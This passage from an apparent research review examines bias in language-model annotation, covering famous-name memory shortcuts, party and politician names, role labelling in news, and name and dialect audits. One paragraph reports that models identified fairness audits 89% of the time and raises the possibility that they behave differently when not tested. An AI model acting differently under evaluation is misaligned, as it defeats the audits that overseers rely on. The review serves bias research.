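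*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared how strongly a political news article's sentiment towards a topic influenced the ideology that humans and models assigned to the article. On the partisan topics where all the annotators showed an effect, they agreed on its direction. Zero-shot models consistently exaggerated the link, though the effects were small. Fine-tuning on human labels brought the models' estimates close to the human ones. The study attributes the exaggeration to training text from a period when those topics were polarised. If so, models would be most likely to mislabel articles whose tone is unusual for their political side.

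### Labels that are true of the person but absent from the text

A model can also follow the definition and still take its evidence from the wrong place. Suppose a codebook defines a hero as someone who drives a positive outcome, and tells the annotator to judge only by the text. Two invented news items read:

> Malala Yousafzai spoke at Tuesday's meeting about the school budget.

> Sana Karimi spoke at Tuesday's meeting about the school budget.

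Neither item describes an outcome, so the right label for both women is "neutral". But Yousafzai is famous for her campaign for girls' education, and text about her often casts her as a hero. Suppose her name gives a model prior odds of 4 to 1 for "hero" over "neutral", while the unknown name gives odds of 1 to 4. The sentence is equally probable under either label, so it leaves those odds unchanged.

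| Name | Prior odds, hero to neutral | Evidence in the text | Probability of "hero" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sana Karimi | 1 to 4 | None either way | 20% |
| Malala Yousafzai | 4 to 1 | None either way | 80% |
| Malala Yousafzai | 4 to 1 | 100 to 1 for "neutral" | 4% |

The model labels Yousafzai a hero and Karimi neutral for doing the same thing. As with any label prior, strong evidence in the text would outweigh what the model remembers about the name, so this memory should bias the label most when the text contains no relevant evidence.

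Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, found this pattern for simple facts about people. They chose 995 public figures from the most viewed biographies on English Wikipedia and created up to four control names for each. These shared the figure's first name or surname, differed from the real name by one small edit, or were entirely invented. They put the names into identical short texts and asked for the person's occupation, age bracket, country of residence and gender. They instructed the model to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to answer that it could not determine the label.

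Some texts contradicted the figure's real life, for instance by describing them as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others gave only irrelevant details, such as that the person had joined a community choir. Wang and Song tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna in late October 2026. When asked about the names alone, the models recognised 93% to 99% of the figures.

When the text contradicted what the models had learned about a famous person, none of them gave the learned label. When the text was uninformative, Claude and Gemini didn't supply an occupation, age or country from memory, but GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's real occupation 17.0% of the time, age bracket 14.9% and country 6.8%. It never did so for the invented control names. Wang and Song call this a memory shortcut. Shared first names and surnames had no effect, so the model was using what it had learned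 about the particular person rather than general associations with the name.

Of the 359 unsupported labels that GPT-5.6 Luna gave, 354 (98.6%) were true of the famous person, so ordinary accuracy checks miss the problem. A researcher who compares the labels with an encyclopedia will find few errors, and a human coder who recognises the name may make the same inference as the model. A random sample may also contain few short, uninformative texts about famous people. To find labels that the model took from memory, a researcher has to deliberately include such texts and check whether each text supports its label.

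Instructions can make the problem worse. When Wang and Song offered a bonus for every specific answer, the rate for occupation rose from 17.0% to 29.3%. A warning that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project raised it to 25.7%, although the warning was ostensibly meant to improve the work. Claude and Gemini stayed at or near zero in both cases.

Memory shortcuts introduce differences between people who are prominent in the training text and people who aren't. This is not in itself majority-viewpoint bias, because an actor's occupation is a fact and not a majority opinion. GPT-5.6 Luna's occupation effect was 30.7 percentage points for figures with sustained public attention, compared with 7.3 for those with a single month of fame. A dataset built this way would contain more information about famous people than its source texts do.

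Prior knowledge can also affect how models evaluate people. In brief applicant profiles that mentioned only hobbies, a famous name raised Gemini's rating of leadership suitability by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale, from an average of 1.08. GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings rose by 0.22 points, but this increase did not clearly hold up in the data Wang and Song had set aside for confirmation.

### When the text points the other way

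The perfect scores on contradictory texts are reassuring, but a phrase like "a plumber in Winnipeg" leaves little room for interpretation. Political stance and tone are harder to judge, so a model's labels can reflect a reputation as well as the text.

In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos. They attached one of four party names, or none, to each statement and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models whether it was positive, negative or neutral. Naming the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely. Naming the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect.

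In an earlier experiment with the same statements, ten human coders also reacted to party names, but only to those of the Greens and the Freedom Party, while the models reacted to those of the two centrist parties as well. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders, measured by Krippendorff's α, was 0.68 for statements attributed to the centre-left Social Democrats and 0.37 for those attributed to the Freedom Party.

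Statements labelled neutral without a party name were more likely to change their label when one was added, which suggests that the models were partly using the name to supply what the text left unclear. There was also some sign that reputation overrode the text, as the OpenAI models were more likely than the human coders to move a statement from "positive" to "neutral" when it carried the Freedom Party's name. On 200 statements about less divisive subjects, Vallejo Vera and Driggers found no systematic difference between parties. The models seem to rely on a party's name mostly where its position is well known, which fits the idea of a dominant narrative about who holds which view.

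Individual politicians' names have a similar effect. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted 1,319 politicians' names into 450 news sentences and asked seven models for the sentiment towards the politician. They kept only sentences that still made sense after the swap, so the correct label did not depend on the name. They measured each sentence's inconsistency by entropy, which is zero when every name gets the same label and rises as the labels spread out. If 80% of names made a sentence "positive" and 20% made it "neutral", its entropy would be 0.72 bits.

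All seven models were inconsistent in all six languages tested. They favoured politicians of the left and centre and gave more negative labels to those of the right and far right. Larger models were more accurate but had stronger political leanings, perhaps because they had learned more about each politician. Elbouanani and colleagues did not compare these leanings with public opinion, so their results show that reputation affects labels but do not show that the majority's opinion of a politician prevails. The models in both political studies are also at least two generations old. Wang and Song's newer models did well with contradictory facts, but that doesn't show how they would handle a mildly pro-immigration sentence from a far-right party.

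Whether a model is wrong to use a speaker's reputation depends on what the label should record. Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* that a stance belongs fundamentally to a person, not to a message. If a researcher wants to know what the speaker thinks, the party's name is useful evidence, especially when the statement is vague, such as a promise to deal with immigration. But the Austrian coders were judging the stance that each statement conveyed. For that purpose, a model that reads the party's usual position into an atypical statement hides a departure that a researcher might want to find.

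### Hiding the name and running the text twice

Name masking replaces each name with a placeholder such as "[PERSON]" before the model sees the text. In Wang and Song's experiment, masking cut GPT-5.6 Luna's memory shortcuts to zero, as did adding one sentence to remind the model that the person might only share a famous person's name. Accuracy on occupation, age and country stayed at 99% or higher when the text stated them.

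The two methods differed on gender. With names masked, all three models identified gender perfectly from the pronouns. The reminder made GPT-5.6 Luna too cautious, and its accuracy on gender fell from 85.9% to 77.7%. But masking needs software that reliably finds every name, and it removes information that a study of gender or ethnicity may need. It may also fail on longer articles, where a model could identify a famous person from other details.

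Paired inference means labelling each text both with and without the name and comparing the results. This doubles the number of queries, but it shows which labels depend on the name. Wang and Song's comparison flagged 12.5% of GPT-5.6 Luna's items, 6.3% of Claude's and 1.6% of Gemini's. When the text did support a label, the comparison wrongly flagged at most 1% of items. Using the answer given without the name wherever the two differed raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%. A flag shows that the name affected the label, but not why. Claude took no occupations, ages or countries from memory, and its differences probably arose because first names hint at gender.

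Finance researchers have used the same comparison. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), hiding the name "Facebook" in a headline changed GPT-3.5's output. In *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024), Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto asked seven models to rate Japanese earnings reports from 1 to 5 with and without the company's name. The name changed about a third of GPT-3.5's ratings, 18% of GPT-4o's and 12% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. Stronger models tended to change less, but larger models leaned more in the study of politicians, so greater ability doesn't reliably reduce the influence of names. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which researchers could measure by labelling the unmasked text twice.

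A difference between masked and unmasked labels can also mean that the mask removed legitimate evidence. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) found that sentiment scores from full earnings-call transcripts explained stock returns better than scores from anonymised ones. The anonymised transcripts had lost useful information. If the full transcripts had done better because the model had memorised what happened to each company's shares, their advantage should have been larger for calls from before the model's knowledge cutoff, but it was not noticeably larger than for later calls.

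The same could happen with the Mill Street story. If the software replaced "Officer Clare Dunn" with "[PERSON]", it would hide any reputation attached to her name but also delete the evidence that she was a police officer. Replacing only her name, to give "Officer [PERSON]", would keep that evidence.

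## Heroes, villains and victims: labelling roles in news and stories

News articles seldom state who the hero or the villain is, so a model has to infer the roles from the whole text. Where the text is unclear, it may fill them in from a familiar storyline. Stammbach, Antoniak and Ash (2022), in *Heroes, Villains, and Victims, and GPT-3*, showed that a language model could attempt this task without training examples. For each of 66 articles about fracking from a Colorado newspaper, they asked GPT-3 "Who is the villain in the following text?" and repeated the question for the hero and the victim. GPT-3 matched the human coders on 63% of roles, compared with 33% for an older method based on word lists.

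GPT-3 did best on victims, at 90%. But the coders had named the public as the victim in 19 of 20 cases, so always answering "the public" would have scored 95%. On heroes and villains, where the answers varied more, GPT-3 scored 50% and 47%.

GPT-3 also named someone for nearly every role in every article, although the coders found only 57 roles to label. Stammbach and colleagues left the roughly 140 surplus answers out of the score. If an article has no hero, a model that must name one can rely on little besides its prior. The researchers suggest letting the model answer "not applicable".

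### From an article to a storyline

Das and colleagues built on this work, but they wanted whole storylines as well as roles. They took about 2,000 American news articles on immigration and 2,000 on gun control, and processed each set in eight steps:

1. A parser finds events, each consisting of a verb and its object. The Mill Street item contains (pull, children), (check, identity) and (hold, him), among others.
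2. A small model decides which nearby events are causally linked. It might link (check, identity) to (hold, him).
3. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B turns each linked pair into a sentence that includes the people involved, such as "Officer Dunn held the migrant who had rescued two children while colleagues checked his identity."
4. Llama 3.3 70B lists the characters in the articles. Software sorts similar names together, and the researchers name the resulting groups, such as "immigrants" and "law enforcement".
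5. DeepSeek assigns each character in a sentence to a group and a role, and records whether the sentence supports or opposes immigration.
6. Software compares every pair of sentences. If the same group has different roles in the two, or if their stances differ, it adds a cannot-link constraint, which is a penalty for putting both in the same cluster.
7. A clustering algorithm groups sentences with similar meanings while trying to avoid the penalties.
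8. DeepSeek reads up to 25 sentences from each cluster and writes a one-sentence summary of the storyline, called a narrative schema.

The immigration articles produced about 37,000 sentences, 33 million constraints and 150 clusters. One schema describes exploited immigrants whose advocates push for legal status, and another describes illegal immigration as a cause of crime and job competition.

Mistakes can occur well before role labelling. In a test on human-labelled event pairs, the small model in step 2 found 78% of the true causal links, but only 47% of the links it proposed were correct.

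### How one wrong role moves a story

Suppose the right label for the man in the Mill Street sentence is "hero" but DeepSeek writes "threat" in step 5. In step 7, the algorithm puts each sentence in the cluster with the lowest cost:

cost = squared distance from the cluster's centre + *w* × number of conflicting sentences in the cluster

The distance measures how much the sentence's meaning differs from the cluster's average. The weight *w* sets the size of the penalty, and Das and colleagues used 0.01 for immigration. Suppose one cluster contains 30 sentences about heroic immigrants, at a squared distance of 0.40, and another contains 30 about dangerous immigrants, at 0.60.

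| Role given to the man | Cost of the "hero" cluster | Cost of the "threat" cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Hero | 0.40 | 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90 |
| Threat | 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.60 |

The algorithm groups the rescue with stories about heroic immigrants if DeepSeek labels the role correctly, but with stories about dangerous immigrants if it doesn't, even though the wording is closer to the first cluster. The algorithm then recalculates each cluster's centre, so many such mistakes would also pull similar, correctly labelled sentences into the wrong cluster.

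The last step would probably hide the mistake. DeepSeek receives only sentences from the half of the cluster nearest its centre, and a rescue among crime stories is likely to be in the other half. The schema would describe dangerous immigrants, and the rescue would be counted as an example of that schema.

The pipeline can also lose a role that DeepSeek labelled correctly. If a sentence contains several characters from one group with different roles, the software keeps only the most common role. For example, it reduces a sentence about two injured migrants and the migrant who rescued them to "immigrants: victim".

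Das and colleagues partly judged the clusters by their purity, the share of sentences whose full set of roles matches the most common set in their cluster. The constraints raised purity from 26.9% to 32.8% for immigration and from 29.2% to 36.7% for gun control. But purity only compares the model's labels with one another, so a model that called every immigrant a victim would probably produce purer clusters than one that recognised the exceptions.

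A test with human judges avoids this circularity. The judges saw two sentences from one cluster and one from another, and had to find the odd one out. The constraints raised their accuracy from 75% to 85% for gun control, but accuracy fell from 86% to 83% for immigration. Das and colleagues suggest this may be because they used a weaker penalty for immigration, or because annotators agreed less on that topic throughout.

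### What a rating of 4 out of 5 leaves open

Two annotators checked 50 sentences per topic and rated the character labels 4.0 out of 5 on average for immigration and 4.73 for gun control. The five points were for including all the characters, putting them in the right groups, giving them the right roles, identifying the stance and inventing nothing.

An average of 4.0 over 50 sentences means that the labels lost 50 of 250 possible points. Depending on how many of those points were lost on roles, anywhere from none to all of the sentences could have a wrong role. A separate score for roles would show how many were wrong, but not whom the errors affected. Suppose 10 of the 50 sentences portray immigrants as heroes, and the model gets 10 roles wrong. The role score would be 80% whether those errors were scattered across the sample or the model had turned every heroic immigrant into a victim.

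The published error analysis gives one example of each kind of failure, and the two most relevant examples point in different directions. In one, a Florida school district planned to offer its foreign teachers a chance at permanent residency. DeepSeek labelled the teachers from the Philippines as heroes and the district as neutral, while Das and colleagues thought the district was arguably the hero. If DeepSeek was wrong, its error favoured the immigrants.

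The other article described welfare workers who felt tormented by orders to deny food stamps to legal immigrants. DeepSeek's sentence left out the workers and described the immigrants as tormented instead, and DeepSeek then labelled the immigrants as victims. This looks like a familiar storyline replacing an unusual one, but the familiar storyline may have come from the article, which also discussed the immigrants' hardship at length, rather than from DeepSeek's training.

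### Rare roles and unbalanced labels

*Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News* (Mahmoud, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides three broad roles into 22 archetypes. Protagonists include guardians and martyrs, antagonists include tyrants and deceivers, and innocents include victims and scapegoats. The corpus contains 1,378 articles about climate change and the war in Ukraine, in Bulgarian, English, Hindi, European Portuguese and Russian. Human annotators labelled more than 5,800 mentions of people, countries and organisations. Their agreement was moderate overall, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.56, but it ranged from 0.73 for Bulgarian to between 0.44 and 0.47 for the other languages.

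The archetypes are very unevenly distributed. Among the innocents, 83.6% of the labels are "victim", and the other three archetypes share the rest. An annotator who called every innocent a victim would therefore get a micro F1 of about 0.84 within that category, but a macro F1 of only 0.23, because the F1 would be 0.91 for "victim" and zero for the other three archetypes.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared two ways of labelling all 22 archetypes. They gave GPT-4o written instructions and no examples. They also fine-tuned XLM-R, an older and much smaller multilingual model, on the corpus's labels.

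| Model | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 0.42 | 0.24 |

XLM-R did better when every mention counted equally than when every archetype did. This would be expected if it had learned the common archetypes well and the rare ones poorly. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that it saw too few examples of the rare ones to learn them. GPT-4o was not trained on the corpus's labels, so their imbalance could not affect it in the same way. Its macro F1, which weights every archetype equally, was higher than XLM-R's in all five languages, though only narrowly in Hindi.

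The comparison can't prove this explanation, because the two models also differ in size and in their original training. A cleaner test would fine-tune the same model on balanced and unbalanced versions of the labels. GPT-4o wasn't good at the rare archetypes either, and its scores fell to 0.32 and 0.28 when it had to choose the broad role before the archetype.

Broad roles are much easier to label than specific archetypes. *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) describes an entry in a competition that used the English part of this task. OpenAI's o1 chose the right broad role for 89.4% of mentions but matched the archetype exactly for only 34.5%. The best team managed 95% and 41%. So a model's count of protagonists and antagonists may be fairly reliable even when its count of scapegoats isn't.

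### Familiar casts in climate and energy news

Testing whether models give people the roles they usually play requires looking at which wrong answers the models choose. Otmakhova and Frermann come closest to doing this. They asked six models from 2023 and 2024 to name the hero, villain and victim in 100 American articles about climate change, choosing from ten kinds of stakeholder. The articles came from outlets across the political spectrum.

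Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the best models, had a macro F1 of only 0.35 for heroes, 0.53 for villains and 0.47 for victims. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored between 0.08 and 0.14. Human annotators agreed well on all three roles, with α between 0.67 and 0.81, so the articles were not too ambiguous to label consistently.

The two weakest models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.1 8B, too often chose "environmental activists" as heroes and "pollution" as the villain, though these rarely had those roles in the articles. A bias towards the dominant narrative would produce this pattern, but the same models also overused a rare storyline, in which the economy needs fossil fuels. Otmakhova and Frermann think the models were reacting to surface cues, such as the words "fossil fuels". A model could make both mistakes by matching prominent words to labels without following the argument,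 even if it had no preference for the mainstream account.

GPT-3's individual answers, published by Stammbach and colleagues, are similarly mixed. Local coverage of fracking usually cast the oil and gas industry as the villain. The coders labelled the industry a hero or a victim four times, and GPT-3 missed all four. In an article about an industry association spending $600,000 to fight local fracking bans, the coders labelled the industry the hero and environmental groups the villain, but GPT-3 named the association as the villain. GPT-3 also twice named environmental groups as villains where the coders had named the industry. These cases are too few to establish that GPT-3 leans either way.

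Some evidence also suggests that a stronger model follows the article's own portrayal. In development tests for *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, GPT-4o chose the right broad role 93% of the time when given the full article and 95% when given a summary that kept the article's slant. With a neutral summary, its accuracy fell to 69%. If GPT-4o had been labelling people by reputation alone, removing the slant should have made little difference. Its accuracy with neutral summaries may reflect the facts in the summary, what GPT-4o already knew about the people, or both.

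### Letting the model invent the role

A fixed list limits every character to one of a few roles. Hobson, Ruths and Piper (2025), in *Evaluating Taxonomy Free Character Role Labeling (TF-CRL) in News Stories*, instead asked models to write their own short label, with a core role and an optional modifier, such as "Righteous Protester". With a fixed list, an annotator would have to choose between "hero" and "victim" for the man on Mill Street. A label like "Detained Rescuer" would record both the rescue and his six hours in custody.

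One study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B on 120 news articles. Crowdworkers read each article and ranked the models' labels and a trained research assistant's label. GPT-4o's labels had an average rank of 2.05, where 1 is best, and the human labels averaged 2.78. The crowdworkers judged 97% of GPT-4o's labels faithful to the article, compared with 81% of the human labels.

This is good evidence that the labels are accurate enough for readers, but weaker evidence against majority-viewpoint bias. If raters prefer familiar text, as Zhang and colleagues argue, they may also prefer labels that fit the usual story about a person. Having the article in front of them should limit this effect but may not remove it.

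Open labels also reveal roles that a fixed list misses. In technology news, many characters were investors or observers, who are not heroes, villains or victims. In coverage of the war in Ukraine, GPT-4o labelled both Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Vladimir Putin as leaders, but described Zelenskyy as "resilient" and Putin as "authoritarian".

But the labels are hard to count. Across five topics, GPT-4o produced 31,192 different ones, and merging synonyms only reduced this to 25,458. The merging relied on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, which often place opposites close together. Hobson and colleagues cite "Accuser" and "Accused", and "Cruel Leader" and "Heroic Leader". Merging such pairs can erase the difference a researcher wants to study.

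Bias is also harder to detect with open labels than with a fixed list. With a fixed list, a researcher can count how often a model labels migrants a "threat" and compare the total with human coding. With open labels, the bias could be spread over hundreds of adjectives, with one group called "resilient" and another "defiant" for the same conduct. Hobson and colleagues acknowledge that models' political leanings could affect the roles they assign.

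One compromise is to ask for both a fixed label and an open one. In *Narrative Similarity Detection Using Character Roles*, Barancová and Sileno had the small model Gemma 3 4B label each film character as a hero, villain, victim or "other", and also give each one an open label. Adding these roles helped software find other summaries of the same film. The share of correct first matches rose from 50% to 60% with one text encoder, but only from 61% to 63% with the best one. Barancová and Sileno also regard the models' biases as an unsolved problem.

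When Hobson and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the characters in coverage of the war in Ukraine into fixed roles, it labelled Zelenskyy a hero in 82% of articles, Putin a villain in 92% and Ukraine a victim in 87%. The articles may well have portrayed them that way. But a model that ignored the articles and labelled everyone by reputation would produce similar or higher percentages, so plausible results can't establish that the labels came from the text.

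### Swapping the groups

So far, there is little direct evidence that models assign roles by dominant narrative. The errors of two small models on climate news fit the idea, and so do a few of GPT-3's, but both have other explanations. Stories that models write themselves provide indirect evidence. Lucy and Bamman, cited by Stammbach and colleagues, found that GPT-3's stories portrayed feminine characters as less powerful. But writing a story is a different task from labelling one, because the label is supposed to follow a text that someone else wrote. All the role-labelling models described here also date from early 2025 or before.

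A direct test would keep the story fixed and change only the group. For Mill Street, one version could begin "A man from Eritrea who was carrying no papers", and the other could replace "Eritrea" with "Leeds". The police would have the same reason to hold either man, so a model should give both the same role. The original wording, about entering the country without papers, wouldn't work because no version about a citizen could match it.

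The test also needs stories in which the man does harm, such as a robbery. Otherwise a model that is only less likely to label migrants as heroes would look the same as one that gives migrants worse labels whatever they do. The table shows invented results for two models.

| Story and correct role | Man's origin | Correct labels, careless model | Correct labels, model that follows the "dangerous migrant" narrative |
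|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, hero | Eritrea | 80% | 60% |
| Rescue, hero | Leeds | 80% | 90% |
| Robbery, threat | Eritrea | 80% | 95% |
| Robbery, threat | Leeds | 80% | 75% |

Both models are right 80% of the time overall. But the second is 30 percentage points worse at recognising a rescuer, and 20 points better at recognising a robber, when the man is from Eritrea.

Researchers would first have to establish the dominant narrative by having people label roles in a sample of mainstream coverage. If that coverage mostly presents migrants as victims, a biased model should mislabel migrant rescuers as victims, not threats. Without this step, researchers could attribute almost any difference between the groups to a dominant narrative after seeing the results.

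Related tests exist for conflict reporting. *Poli-Bias* (2026) fills the same 61 templates with different pairs of countries, and includes a set with the names masked. One of the biases it defines is assigning responsibility differently depending on the country. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) changes how a report refers to an armed actor, for example from "the military" to "the security forces". It also makes a harmless edit elsewhere in the sentence to show how often a label changes for no good reason. A test of story roles should include the same control.

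However, those word changes are close to synonyms, so they don't test what happens when opposing sides trade places. Such a test would also need larger samples. With "security forces", 2 of 12 labels changed (16.7%), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 48%.

Human coders should label the same stories, but no coder should see both versions of a story. Coders may also react to the group, as the Austrian coders did to party names, and researchers would then need to compare the model's gap with theirs. Researchers should compare the assigned roles before any clustering, because a pipeline like the one for immigration news can correctly put a story about a migrant and a story about a man from Leeds in different clusters, even when both men have the right role.

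Invented pairs control the wording but may be simpler than real news, so real articles that reverse the usual roles would be a useful second test. Mahmoud and colleagues' corpus includes some, such as a report of a speech in which Putin claims that Russia had to act to protect people and that the West hoped to break Russia. An annotator who follows that article's portrayal would label the West as an antagonist, whatever the annotator thinks of the war. If a model does markedly worse on such articles than on equally difficult ones with the usual roles, and its wrong answers assign the usual roles, the dominant narrative is the most likely explanation.

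## How names and dialect change the labels people receive

Swapping Eritrea for Leeds in the Mill Street story is a matched-pair audit. The researcher changes one cue to a person's identity, keeps the rest of the text the same, and compares how often each version receives a label. Economists first used the method on employers, sending them fictitious job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. In a well-known American experiment from 2004, applications with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, as Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). Sociolinguists have a similar test for speech, called matched guise, in which listeners rate speakers who say the same thing in different dialects.

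### What the gap measures

For a yes-or-no label, the result of an audit is a gap:

gap = share of minority versions labelled "yes" − share of majority versions labelled "yes"

The gap between two groups' label rates depends only on pairs whose two versions receive different labels. Gao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, whether to call back applicants with identical histories. Out of 24,024 pairs, it chose only the White-named applicant 953 times and only the Black-named applicant 443 times. The gap in callback rates, Black-named minus White-named, is (443 − 953)/24,024, or −2.1 percentage points.

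If the model's answers don't vary at random, the name must have caused this difference, because nothing else changed. But the gap doesn't show which of the two labels was right, so it is not an error rate. It can also hide changes in opposite directions, which cancel out. The name changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's decision in 5.8% of pairs, nearly three times the net gap. A name can suggest age and class as well as ethnicity, so the gap alone can't show which of these the model responded to.

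### Small effects from names

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about annotation. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg collected more than 4 million judgments from 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In the first experiment, Törnberg placed 200 first names in 211 brief self-introductions, such as "Hi, I'm Darnell. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was intelligent, lazy or hireable.

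Most gaps were a few percentage points or less when averaged over the models. Compared with White names, Asian names made "intelligent" 4.3 points more likely, but "confident" 3.6 points less likely and "leader" 3.2 points less likely. Hispanic names made "intelligent" 3.6 points more likely and "poor" 2.2 points more likely. Black names made "gossipy" 1.9 points more likely and "aggressive" 1.2 points more likely. All four minority groups scored lower on self-discipline, with gaps ranging from 2.6 points for Arab names to 6.0 for Black names.

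Törnberg ran 2,964 tests, covering 19 models, 39 questions and four groups, and 116 (3.9%) were significant after correction for multiple testing. The correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, conventionally to 5%, so most of the 116 are probably real. But many of these differences were significant in only one or two models. For instance, only one model rated Black names significantly more aggressive, though 18 of the 19 differed in that direction.

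Törnberg emphasizes this agreement in direction. It would be very unlikely if each model's lean were an independent coin toss, but all the models received the same names and texts, so an oddity in those could push them all the same way. The Arab list includes Rajesh and Alain. The list of Black women's names includes Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which may suggest an older woman, while the White list includes Madison. Age could well matter, since *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026), which had six models choose between names to fill a blank in a sentence, found that a name's gender and age affected the choice more than its race.

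The introductions also contain very little evidence. A liking for routine reveals almost nothing about whether someone is a leader, so a model has to rely heavily on its label prior, and this is when a name can change the answer most. Names may have less effect in fuller texts. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on realistic files for hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, a Black name changed the chance of being shortlisted by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +0.2). However, this study differs from Törnberg's in its models, tasks and texts, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

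Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models can usually identify an obvious audit. When the candidates in a ranking had identical files but different names, the models always ranked them equal. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties may simply reflect the identical files. But a model that can identify a test could behave differently on an ordinary dataset, so the researchers also ran a disguised version that spread the names over files of varying quality. They found no significant differences there either.

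### Much larger effects from dialect

In the second experiment, Törnberg compared Standard American English with African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak and that has its own consistent grammar. The study used 15 pairs of self-introductions and 20 pairs of messages expressing frustration or confrontation. The AAVE versions used nine documented features of the dialect, so "They are going to be late" might become "They gon' be late". The table compares the two experiments on the questions they shared. Gaps are in percentage points, averaged over the 19 models.

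| Question | Black name instead of White name | AAVE instead of Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Poor | +0.5 | +7.8 |

Every model rated the AAVE texts less professional, by between 14.5 and 98.8 points. On the messages, AAVE made the label "angry" 15.3 points more likely and "toxic" 9.1 points more likely. The most extreme model, Llama 4 Maverick, never labelled the standard introductions as coming from someone who had been in prison, but did so for 22% of the AAVE versions.

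The forced yes-or-no answers make these numbers harder to interpret. In the name experiment, for example, models had to answer "yes" if the statement was more likely than not. Under such a rule, a dialect that lowers a model's probability of "yes" from 55% to 45% on every text produces a gap of 100 points, while one that lowers it from 95% to 55% produces no gap. So a gap of −77 means that most labels flipped, not that the probability fell by 77 points, and a small gap for names could hide a larger change in probability. The models also had no way to answer that a text didn't include the information.

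Törnberg's format may have enlarged the dialect gaps too, because the batches of ten texts mixed the two varieties. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three older models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The differences were mostly small to moderate when the models saw one tweet at a time, but usually grew when they saw both versions of a tweet together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Labelling each text in a separate request would avoid the comparison but would not remove the underlying bias.

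Some models also refused to answer, especially about negative traits. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable answers to 70% of the name questions, and the three Gemini models did so for 75% to 80% of the dialect questions. Törnberg excluded the missing answers and found no sign that any model refused more often for one dialect than for the other, but the results for these models on traits such as drug use are based on less data.

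Sets of 15 and 20 pairs are small, and repeating the pairs 50 times doesn't add variety. Törnberg's tests allow for this by treating each pair as one observation, but texts built from a list of features may not resemble what people write. Kondapally and colleagues used real tweets, from a public collection in which crowdworkers rewrote AAVE tweets in standard English. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, point out that the instructions told the crowdworkers to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, and that many also removed swear words. The two versions therefore differ in formality and profanity as well as dialect. Törnberg's pairs were designed to change only the dialect features. AAVE received worse ratings with both kinds of text, which is better evidence than either result alone.

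### What "professional" describes

Harvey and colleagues note that Standard American English usually means the English of professional and academic settings. If so, when a model labels AAVE unprofessional, the label may partly reflect a convention. Törnberg replies that AAVE is fully rule-governed, so there is no linguistic basis for marking it down. That answers the claim that AAVE is faulty English, but a convention about professional speech doesn't need a linguistic basis.

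The codebook therefore has to define what the label should record, which Törnberg's questions do not do. If "professional" means written in the English that most offices expect, many of the models' answers may be correct. If it means courteous and focused on the work, dialect should make no difference, and the models have applied the majority's norm instead of the definition.

The same ambiguity probably affects "educated speaker". AAVE lowered that label by 68.8 points but lowered "attended university" by only 6.1. This suggests that the models treated the first question as one about style, although the second gap may be small because the texts gave little reason to answer "yes" in either dialect. Convention is a much weaker excuse for the other results, and it can't justify rating the same complaint as angrier, or its author as more likely to have been in prison, when it is written in AAVE.

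### The reversal on hireability

The models favoured most of the minority groups on hireability, whereas human employers in the earlier experiments had favoured White names. All 19 models rated people with Arab names more hireable than people with White names, by 7.6 points on average, and 12 of these gaps were significant. All 19 also rated people with Black names higher than people with White names, though the gap was not significant for any single model. People with Asian names were rated 3.0 points higher than people with White names, and people with Hispanic names were rated no higher.

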